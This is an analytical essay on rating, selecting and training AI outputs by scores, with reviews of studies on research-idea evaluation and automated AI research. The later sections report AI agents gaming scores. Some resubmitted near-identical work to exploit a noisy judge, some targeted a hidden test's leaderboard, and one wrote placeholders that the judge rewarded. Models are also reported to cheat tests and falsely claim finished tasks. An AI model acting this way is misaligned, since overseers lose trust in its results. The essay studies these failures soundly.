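- GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training, so the comparison between the smaller models is the better evidence, and its safety gain is small.
- The helpfulness scale gives its lowest mark, 1 out of 4, to a bare refusal. Training a model to add alternatives to its refusals raises that mark almost by definition, which may explain much of the gain of more than a point on malicious requests.
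- The automated tests measured helpfulness only on safe answers, so two models could be compared on different sets of questions.
- OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the tests.

Yuan and colleagues graded harm on a scale that combines severity with likelihood, and their summary of it doesn't mention reversibility. As they summarise it, an answer with a catastrophic but extremely unlikely outcome fits both the highest category and the lowest. Limits matter most for such answers, so a team that borrows the scale should decide in advance how to treat them.

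*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, which can make them more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. This suits topics where any partial answer is risky, while safe completion works better when only the details are dangerous.

### Limits that tighten as an output nears use

Strict limits favour whatever people already use, because it has a track record. The 0.1 eV limit, for example, would exclude about a fifth of the crystals that chemists have made. If such limits apply to every idea from the start, a new output may never get the evidence it needs to pass them.

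The usual reply is that the limits don't have to be the same at every stage. An idea on paper can't spoil any vaccine, so the engineer can be lenient until people start to depend on it. Her limits might look like this:

| Stage | What the roof panel must show | Who or what is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Idea on paper | Nothing dangerous in the text, and a safe way to test it | Nobody |
| Test with bottles of water | About a 10% chance of working | The engineer's time |
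| Trial with vaccine, checked every morning | 30 nights without a failure, with ice packs ready | A few replaceable vials |
| Routine use | About 300 nights without a failure, in wet and dry seasons, and an indicator on every vial | Patients |

With these limits, the roof panel can start with a 20% chance of working, whereas a single limit of 99% would have excluded it immediately.

Staged limits work only if an output passes through the stages. A chatbot's answer to a worried parent has only one stage, because the parent may act on it within a minute, so the strictest limit has to apply immediately. The strictest limit also has to apply immediately to text that is dangerous to publish, such as a recipe for a poison. A lenient early limit is safe only while somebody enforces the later ones. If the clinic runs short of ice packs and borrows the prototype, the vaccine's safety depends on a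 panel that has been checked only for whether it would waste time.

Staging also doesn't make testing free. If 200 designs pass the first limit and the engineer can build only 20, her ranking decides which ones get tested, and if she ranks by expected reliability, most of them would be variations on the ice packs. Each design she builds still needs its 300 nights of trials. She can make that requirement easier to meet by paying for the trials, but she can't safely remove it by lowering the final limit.

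## Checking ratings against results

A rater who gives one of the engineer's cooling designs a 4 for "will it work?" is forecasting a 60–90% chance that it will. To test such forecasts, somebody has to build some of the designs and count how many work.

If the engineer builds only the ten designs with the highest marks, she won't find out whether the ones with the lowest marks would have worked. The ten will probably also perform worse than she expects, even if her raters are unbiased, because high marks are partly luck and the luck doesn't carry over to the prototype. This is called regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.4, designs that scored 2 points above average would score only about 0.8 points above it if new raters marked them.

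Drawing the designs at random, without looking at their marks, avoids both problems. She can draw more heavily from the novel designs if she weights the results to match. A second set of raters should then mark the finished prototypes on the same questions, using the temperature logs but without knowing the first marks or who wrote the design. If 20 of the designs she builds had a 4 for "will it work?" and only 7 work, the success rate is 35%. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 59%, which is enough to say that the raters were too optimistic.

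### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran this test on research ideas from the 2024 study, in which experts had rated the AI ideas as more novel. The model that wrote the AI ideas is now outdated, but the results are still useful evidence of how inaccurate expert ratings can be.

Each participating researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, written by either a human or an AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and could change experimental details but not the method. 43 researchers carried out 19 human and 24 AI ideas, averaging 103 hours each. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average marks out of 10, with each idea counted once.

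| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | p-value for the difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.59 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.18 |

Scores for AI ideas fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, while scores for human ideas barely changed. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures.

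The human ideas scored higher on every measure afterwards, but the study doesn't show that they turned out better. With each idea as one data point, none of the differences is significant. The human lead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score is significant only if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point. Neither the human nor the AI ideas did well. On the reviewers' form, an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major AI conference.

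The study provides little evidence about feasibility because the second form had no question on it. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing part of the method, and Si and colleagues excluded that project. Excluding it avoided distorting the comparison, but an idea that nobody can carry out as written isn't feasible, and the engineer should record it as a failure.

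The researchers with AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for those with human ideas. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain much.

### Why the marks fell

Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". This reviewer was judging how useful the idea would be if it worked, not how likely it was to work. After the experiments, almost every reviewer considered the measured performance. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

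Reviewers also found experimental flaws that they had missed on paper, such as absent comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Some of these may be the fault of the person who implemented the idea. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper reported numbers without discussing what had produced them, and another researcher might have included that discussion. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on a system for generating research ideas, argues more generally that the results of executing an idea depend on both its quality and the skill of whoever implements it. Having two people implement the same design would help separate these effects, but it would double the cost.

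The third reason was that some plans were too expensive. Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, called for human judges, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Reviewers had liked one of these plans largely because native speakers would rate the results. A language model rated them instead, and a reviewer then called the lack of human evaluation a weakness. But this explains little of the fall, since leaving out all six ideas makes the AI ideas' average losses slightly larger.

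The researchers also repaired some of the plans. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and others lacked basic comparisons, which the researchers added. Human and AI ideas each needed about three changes on average. The later scores are therefore for the repaired versions, and the ideas as written might have scored lower.

### Could regression to the mean explain the fall?

Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within topics. If they had picked the highest-rated ideas, some fall in ratings would have been inevitable. A random draw can still include ideas that earlier reviewers happened to overrate, and there is a rough way to check for this.

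The ratings of the AI ideas fell further than those of the human ideas, by the sum of the AI lead before the experiments and the human lead afterwards. For effectiveness, that is 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83. Among all the ideas in the 2024 study, the AI lead on expected effectiveness was only 0.38. If chance explains the larger lead among the ideas that researchers carried out, a fairer estimate of the extra fall is 0.38 + 0.66 = 1.04.

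| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lead before, ideas carried out | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Human lead after | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extra fall of AI ideas | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.35 |
| AI lead before, all ideas in the 2024 study | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Extra fall, using that lead | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

On this estimate, regression to the mean accounts for about a tenth of the extra fall in the novelty score and nearly half of the extra fall in the overall score, though it could account for less. The last two rows use only the AI ideas that the model had ranked highest. If some of the others came from the set that a researcher picked by hand, which had higher overall scores to begin with, their high starting scores weren't all due to luck.

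The table also shows why the significant result and the non-significant one don't conflict. Most of the extra fall in the AI ideas' scores comes from the lead they had on paper. That lead disappeared after the experiments, but 43 projects are too few to settle whether the human ideas moved ahead.

Regression to the mean is much stronger for individual ideas. The correlation between a proposal's ratings and those of the resulting paper was close to zero for most criteria. For AI ideas it was −0.02 on novelty, 0.17 on effectiveness and −0.32 on excitement, so AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. With 24 ideas, even the −0.32 could be due to chance.

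The original marks may still have had some value, since noise alone would hide much of it. Yu and colleagues put the reliability of the original novelty marks at 0.415. If the later marks had a reliability of 0.6 (a guess), even perfect forecasts would show a correlation of only √(0.415 × 0.6) ≈ 0.5. The 95% interval for the novelty correlation runs from about −0.42 to 0.39, so the forecasts could have been fairly good. Even so, a funder who had picked the top-rated ideas from this set would have gained no measurable benefit.

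### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Few teams can spare the roughly 4,400 hours of skilled work that those 43 projects took. Testing against published papers takes less work, because somebody has already run the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods compared in the same paper, removed the results, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 older pairs to train GPT-4.1 and 1,585 newer ones to test it. The finished system could also search for earlier papers.

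The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. To compare it with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs and recruited 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of these pairs, compared with 64.4% for the system.

That gap is seven pairs and may be due to chance. The pairs were also hard, so 48.9% doesn't measure how well experts forecast in general. Still, these results give no sign that five specialists voting together do better than chance. The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time.

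Untrained models scored close to 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That may understate the models' ability, because each model was given every pair in both orders and got no credit if its answer changed. A model that changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs and scored 52% overall would have been right on 65% of the rest.

The trained system relied partly on surface features. Wen and colleagues tested 289 of them, such as how specialised a method sounds. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the others. The system used more than these features, but it will tend to overrate ideas that look like past winners.

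Wen and colleagues also ran a harder test, using 35 unpublished ideas from the 2024 study, some from people and some from AI, that researchers had since carried out. They paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and dropped the ties. The system picked the better one in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always choosing the existing method might also do well if most new ideas fail, so the system should be compared with that rule too.

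Later work hasn't changed the picture much. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that models choose the better of two machine-learning solutions more often than chance but far from perfectly, and that the best results on research ideas still come from models trained on past outcomes. A model trained this way could help the engineer decide which designs to build first. She should also keep building a few at random, because a model trained on old cooling boxes could be wrong about every roof panel, and she wouldn't find out if she built only the designs it recommended.

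### When agents carry out the ideas

Models can now run many experiments themselves, which makes real results easier to get. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed and carried out 50 ideas for training language models. Both Claude models got valid results from a large share of their ideas, and the best ideas beat the existing solution. This works when a program can test the idea in hours and its success can be measured with a number.

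Results on open research questions have been worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

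The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so they might have rated the proposals alone quite favourably.

The problem came in between, when the agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all six within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such approach could work. One author who graded the papers called that conclusion a huge leap.

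A weak test says little about an idea, and the arithmetic is simple. If the roof panel has a 20% chance of working, and a quick test would recognise a working panel only 30% of the time, a failed test should lower the chance to about 15%:

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

If the test would recognise a working panel 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the panel works to about 2%. A failure on a less sensitive test is weaker evidence, so an agent that treats the two failures alike will throw away good ideas, and so will a scoring scheme that records only "failed".

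Kirgis and colleagues also collected forecasts from twelve of their co-authors before sharing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Two rejections are too few to show whether that was too high, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%.

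The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were bad enough that this didn't matter, and they have released the reviews so that others can check. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent found better data but again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution.

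### Scoring methods by measured gains

The same Claude model did much better when it had a score to improve. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor and was scored on three to five safety benchmarks.

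On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap to 1.00. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. A method with shares of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.02 gets 0.17, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.34. A method gets zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve.

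The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For problems a benchmark can measure, these results are much stronger evidence than any rating of a proposal.

To protect the models' other abilities, a gate rejected any method whose trained model had a 95% interval entirely below the original model's on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. A method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, but instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues note that each fall was within its margin of error. But if the true changes were zero, all ten models would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, so training probably did make the models worse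 at following instructions. A stricter gate would require evidence that any loss was small.

The agents' best methods also beat every idea from 28 experienced safety researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the researchers had at most eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would still overstate its method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise. The tests on unseen benchmarks don't correct this comparison, because they compared the agents' methods with untrained models, not with the human proposals.

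Another experiment in the study suggests that revision mattered more than the starting idea. In 30 new runs, the agents each started from one researcher's proposal, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents could abandon the human idea, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are as good as the model's, but it gives no reason to think they are worse.

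Chen and colleagues also tested novelty directly, in two extra runs where the agents could try a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to 65 out of 100, and the methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other. Two cases are too few to show whether novelty and reliability conflict or go together.

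### What scores based on results miss

Some outputs take years to show results. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a program that scores combinations of three research concepts using only papers from before 2025, then tested it against papers from 2025. Its 10,000 top-scoring combinations, out of 1.14 million, included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared that year, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But 1,411 of those 2,424 joined concepts that had never appeared together in an earlier paper, and the top 10,000 included only 29 of these, 2.4 times as many as expected by chance.

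When Artiles and colleagues gave some weight to combinations that existing researchers were unlikely to propose, the program found 40 of the new ones but only 453 in total. With nearly all the weight on unlikeliness, it found none. The setting that predicts familiar work therefore scores best on total hits after one year. They note that less obvious directions may need more time, and that the strongest test would take years. An idea's appearance in a paper also doesn't show that it worked.

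The engineer can't wait years for every result, but she can record "no result yet" separately from "failed" and set a date to check again. Otherwise she would count slow designs as failures, and novel designs are probably slower on average because nobody has made their parts before.

A failure can also be worth having. If the roof panel fails because humid air stops the lining from refreezing, every later design can take that into account. Information theory offers a rough way to give credit for this. A test whose result has probability p of being a success provides on average

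−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. That is 0.72 for a panel with a 20% chance and 0.08 for ice packs with a 99% chance. The formula ignores whether anybody cares about the answer, and it assumes that the test is good enough to settle the question. It works better for choosing which tests to run than for grading the designs afterwards.

A failure is more informative if the proposal defines failure beforehand. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares several kinds of benchmark for research ideas and finds that none requires a proposal to include the result that would refute it. Chen and colleagues addressed part of this problem by making each agent write up its method before seeing any results and not allowing later changes, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards. The engineer could add one line to her template: "I will give up on this design if…"

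Harms that nobody measures don't lower a score. A model can do better on a jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether it resists tricks for getting dangerous help, by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The gate in Chen and colleagues' main experiments didn't check for refusals of harmless requests. In later runs on larger models, they rejected methods that increased these refusals or made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested. They still warn that their methods may have damaged abilities outside the three they measured.

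The same thing can happen with the vaccine box. The temperature log could be perfect for 300 nights while the lining slowly leaks or the panel's weight cracks the clinic roof. Before the trial, the engineer could ask a nurse and a builder to list possible problems that a thermometer wouldn't detect, and have someone inspect the box and the roof for them each week.

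## Using scores to select outputs and train models

A small scoring error does little harm if the score is only recorded beside each design. It does more harm when an engineer builds the highest-scoring design, and more still when a model trains on the scores, because selection and training both favour designs whose scores are too high.

### When variation helps

Suppose the engineer can get cooling designs from two models, X and Y. On a 10-point quality scale, X's designs average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and Y's average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and any design that scores below 3 is unsafe.

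If she asks for ten designs and builds only the best, variation helps her. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

- X: 6 + 1.54 × 1 = 7.5
- Y: 5.5 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 7.8

Y wins although its average design is worse, but only if there are at least four designs to choose from. With three or fewer, X's best design is better.

The same spread does harm if people use every output, as they would with a chatbot that answers worried parents. About 0.1% of X's outputs and 4.8% of Y's fall below the safety limit. Y's lower average explains only part of the difference, because 2.3% of its outputs would still be unsafe if it also averaged 6.

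The best-of-ten figures hold only if she always recognises the best design. If her marks correlate at r with true quality, the design she picks will average only r × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The table uses the same r for both sources.

| Correlation of marks with quality | Average of chosen X design | Average of chosen Y design | Chosen Y designs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
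| 1 | 7.5 | 7.8 | Almost none |
| 0.65 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.8% |

She should choose X if the judge's correlation is below about 0.65. A judge at that level would pick the better of two random designs about 72% of the time. Wen and colleagues' forecasting system did better than 72% on pairs of published ideas, but worse when one idea was unpublished. The break-even correlation would be lower if Y's wider spread made its good designs easier to spot, and higher if judges made more mistakes on unusual designs.

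The last column also assumes that the marks reflect safety. If they measure only how well a design should cool, picking the highest-marked of ten designs does not screen out unsafe ones.

### How selection magnifies a flaw

Random noise in the scores makes selection less useful. A design flaw that consistently raises the score is worse, because choosing from more designs makes the selected design more likely to have that flaw.

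Suppose one design in 100 uses a heat calculation that leaves out humidity, which makes the design look 3 standard deviations better than it is. The judge scores everything else without error.

| Designs to choose from | Chance that the winner has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

With 1,000 designs, the selected design's true quality would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the best available design is 3.2 above. The engineer would do as well with ten designs and an accurate judge. Checking the judge on a random sample might not reveal the problem, since 99% of its scores are right.

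### Three attempts to make models more novel

Training can put similar pressure on a score. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each output as a reward and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers have also pushed models towards novelty by changing them directly, without a reward.

In *LDC*, an early system for research ideas, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained Llama and other small models with separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Users could also turn each criterion up or down. The models are now old, but the paper clearly records what happened as the novelty control went up. Marks are out of 10, and the last column is a simple average of the other two.

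| Novelty control | Novelty | Feasibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.10 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.15 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 6.10 |

Feasibility fell by 1.2 points while novelty rose by 0.9, so a team that tracked only the average would have seen almost no change. Li and colleagues don't say who or what assigned these scores. They report, without figures, that experts found the novelty-steered ideas more creative but sometimes less practical.

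The Llama 3 version scored higher on both novelty and feasibility when all three controls were on and a small network adjusted them sentence by sentence. Experts gave it 5.7 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility, compared with 5.2 and 5.7 for the same model trained without the controls.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for matching the methods in accepted conference papers, not for novelty. The model was given the research question behind a paper and proposed a method. Three language-model agents then discussed whether the proposal matched the paper's method, and the reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For the main tests, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel.

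The table compares the original model with the trained one on questions from one conference, ICLR 2024. Another language model scored each idea alone, then compared ideas from all the systems in pairs.

| | Original model | Trained | Trained, most novel of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, scored alone | 3.77 | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| Feasibility, scored alone | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Novelty, in pairs | 1.15 | 4.26 | 5.00 |
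| Feasibility, in pairs | 5.00 | 1.39 | 1.68 |

The feasibility score fell from 5.00 to 1.68 when outputs were compared in pairs, but by only 0.10 when each was scored alone. The pairwise scale counts wins and stretches the results to run from 1 to 5, so a system that loses nearly every comparison by a small margin gets almost the same score as one that loses by a large margin.

Picking the most novel of ten ideas didn't lower feasibility further on these questions, so the training seems to have caused the drop. This is surprising because the reward didn't explicitly include novelty. The model may have learned to propose the kind of ambitious methods that top conferences accept.

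Experts also rated ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates, on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with the original model, the trained model with best-of-ten selection scored higher on novelty (3.43 against 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower on feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Salimi and colleagues describe their ideas as both more novel and more feasible. That is true compared with the other systems they tested, except GPT Researcher, but not compared with the original model. They give no margins of error for the expert scores, so the feasibility difference could be noise.

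Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) used no reward in *CreativityNeuro*. They ran creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and plain ones such as "Be precise" through six small open models. They found the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that mattered most for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and made those weights larger. They chose the size of the increase by its effect on the Divergent Association Task, the word test described earlier.

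720 people rated the models' answers to two other creativity tests. On one of them, which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a brick, originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell. The models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge also fell by 3.1 percentage points.

In the unmodified models' answers, usefulness was already negatively correlated with originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64). Schapiro and colleagues therefore call the modified models' loss of usefulness an expected by-product of novelty. But a correlation across existing answers can't show that every way of raising originality must reduce usefulness.

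### Hypervolume

To check whether the gains outweighed the loss, Schapiro and colleagues compared hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible scores a set of outputs covers. With two criteria, each output defines a rectangle that stretches from a reference point, such as zero on both criteria, to the output's scores. The hypervolume is the total area inside these rectangles, counting overlaps once. With three criteria, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

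The engineer's designs A (0.90 for novelty, 0.30 for reliability), B (0.60, 0.70), C (0.30, 0.95) and D (0.75, 0.50) cover

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.615

A new design with 0.80 for novelty and 0.60 for reliability would beat D on both criteria and raise the total to 0.645, a gain of 5%. With the reference point at 0.30 on both criteria, the same design would raise the total from 0.15 to 0.18, a gain of 20%. A percentage gain in hypervolume is therefore hard to interpret without the reference point.

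The measure needs no weights, but it counts only outputs on the Pareto front, so a source with a few excellent outputs and many terrible ones can score very well. It suits someone who will pick the best output but would mislead anyone who has to use them all.

The modified models' hypervolume across originality, surprise and usefulness was 15.2% larger, but Schapiro and colleagues don't give the reference point for that calculation. The p-value is 0.18, so chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. People found the modified models' answers more original, but the study doesn't show that the answers combined originality and usefulness better.

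### Does optimisation hide errors?

All three systems lost some practicality or usefulness, and the researchers could see it because they measured it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss losses that nobody sees. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research that makes the next generation of AI safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is secretly pursuing its own goals.

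Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some research tasks have no clear standard for success, and human judgment of them is systematically wrong. Deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one is an example.
2. Training on human approval penalises the errors that reviewers notice. It leaves alone the errors they miss, or even rewards them.
3. The errors that remain are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them.
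4. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be worth little more than one.
5. Anyone who treats those studies as independent will be too confident.

In step 3, hidden errors become a larger share of all errors, but the total number of errors need not increase. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and reviewers would notice 90 of the errors and miss 10. If training removes 80 of the noticeable errors, 20 errors remain. Reviewers still miss the same 10, which are now half of all errors instead of a tenth. The outputs become more dangerous only if training also creates new hidden errors, or if people check less carefully because they see fewer mistakes.

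Training can create new errors that a judge misses. In early versions of *Debate as Reward*, the model learned to write a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge, a language model, could see the published paper, so it filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the paper, and gave the full reward. The researchers found this error when they read the outputs.

Bowkis and colleagues cite results from Anthropic and OpenAI but report no experiment of their own. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Testers caught these serious failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as tasks get harder.

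The best evidence that people miss such behaviour comes from Arcadia Impact, where the alignment team ran groups of four to six Claude agents on safety research for about 16 hours at a time. In one run, agents had to teach a model new concepts, and the researcher in charge reported that they had all stayed focused and submitted valuable work. When the team paused copies of the agents and asked what they were doing, one admitted to submitting variations of the same method to exploit noise in the score. But the run also produced good work, and one case doesn't show how often researchers miss such behaviour or whether they would miss it as often in research done by humans.

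The claim about shared errors is plausible, and such errors could have a large effect. Suppose two judges each approve 20% of unsound designs. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will approve 12%, so the second judge removes half as many bad designs as the engineer expects.

When Arcadia Impact repeated runs, the agents tended to arrive at the same strategies and failures. In one case, the team switched from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and the new agents still chose the same unusual piece of evidence and exploited the same noisy judge. This fits the argument, but both models come from one company, and no human teams or other companies' models worked on the same task. They might have exploited the same loophole if it was obvious.

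To test both claims, researchers could train one copy of a model on reviewers' approval, leave another copy unchanged, have both write reports on questions with known answers, and count the errors that reviewers miss in each copy's reports. They could then compare how often two models from the same family miss the same error with how often two unrelated models do.

### The replies

Science can correct its own mistakes, as physicists did when they gave up the ether. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that this works only if people survive the mistakes, and they might not survive the first powerful AI they wrongly judge safe. This argument is much weaker for outputs that someone can test safely. If every judge overlooks humidity, for example, a month-long test with bottles of water in the rainy season will reveal the mistake.

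Others hope that good judgment will carry over from easier tasks. Researchers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then rely on it to design better ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to grade the new tests, and such a method would already solve much of the original problem.

A third approach is to improve the reviewing, for example by training reviewers better or by having two models debate a claim until a person needs to settle only one small point. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could help but expect some of the small points to remain hard to judge. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. A method is still worth using if people judge the parts of a claim more accurately than the whole claim.

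### Hidden checks

The best methods from Chen and colleagues' agents passed a hidden check, a test whose results neither the model nor the people tuning it see until the work is finished. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come only from tricks for raising the original scores.

Agents can optimize for a hidden test if they see their scores on it. In the Arcadia Impact runs, the agents couldn't see the final test, but a leaderboard showed their scores on it. One agent called the practice test "uninformative" and worked on raising its leaderboard score directly. On another task, a language model judge scored the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so agents resubmitted their work and kept the best result. Keeping the best of ten scores raises the result by about 1.5 standard deviations of the judge's noise, even if the work doesn't improve. Averaging the scores instead would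 remove this advantage.

People can also make a check less reliable by reusing it. Salimi and colleagues tested more than 50 prompts for their judge against the same 177 examples, which seven experts had labelled. In the final version, every proposal the judge approved was a true match, but it found only 30% of the matches. Its published accuracy implies only about 17 approvals in each run, and 17 correct out of 17 is compatible with an error rate as high as 16%. Choosing the judge by its results on those examples also makes it look more accurate than it would be on new ones. Training with the published settings would take about 300,000 verdicts, so even a rare loophole would have many chances to appear.

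### Separate reward terms

A single reward can hide a conflict between criteria. Li and colleagues give an example in which the change that would most improve feasibility is (1, 0), the change for effectiveness is (0, 1), and the change for novelty is (−1, 0). Their equal average is (0, ⅓), so the model improves only in effectiveness because the changes for feasibility and novelty cancel out. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises, as it did with the engineer's design D. *LDC* therefore trains a separate control for each criterion and combines the controls later.

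This lets people choose the balance between novelty and feasibility after training instead of fixing it beforehand, though the two still conflict. Experts gave *LDC* better marks, which is encouraging, but the comparison included no version with the same controls trained on a single combined reward. The gain might have come from the extra controls or from the network that adjusted them.

The stronger reason to keep the terms separate is that someone can monitor each one. In the table of novelty settings, the fall in feasibility is obvious from the separate marks but not from the average. The engineer could stop training when any criterion drops below a limit she set in advance. Safety needs such a limit most, since even when the scores are multiplied, as OpenAI did for safe completions, helpfulness can make up for a borderline safety score.

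Giving each criterion its own reward term doesn't correct a reward that measures its criterion poorly. *LDC*'s novelty reward had a correlation of 0.74 with experts' average scores on 90 ideas, the lowest correlation among the three criteria. The ideas came from three versions of the system that differed in quality, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between versions rather than between ideas from the same version.

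### Changing judges

If a model learns one judge's weaknesses, a different judge may not share them. In *Debate as Reward*, the trained model learned from agents built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and it kept its novelty gains when a Qwen model and then human experts scored its outputs. Using a new judge for the final test therefore helps check whether a gain is real.

Much less evidence supports changing the judge during training. Arcadia Impact changed the scoring weights partway through the run with the noisy judge. The agents worked out that half the score now came from a simulated debate, ran their own debates to study it, and went back to resubmitting the same text. Their instructions to maximise the score and argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this behaviour.

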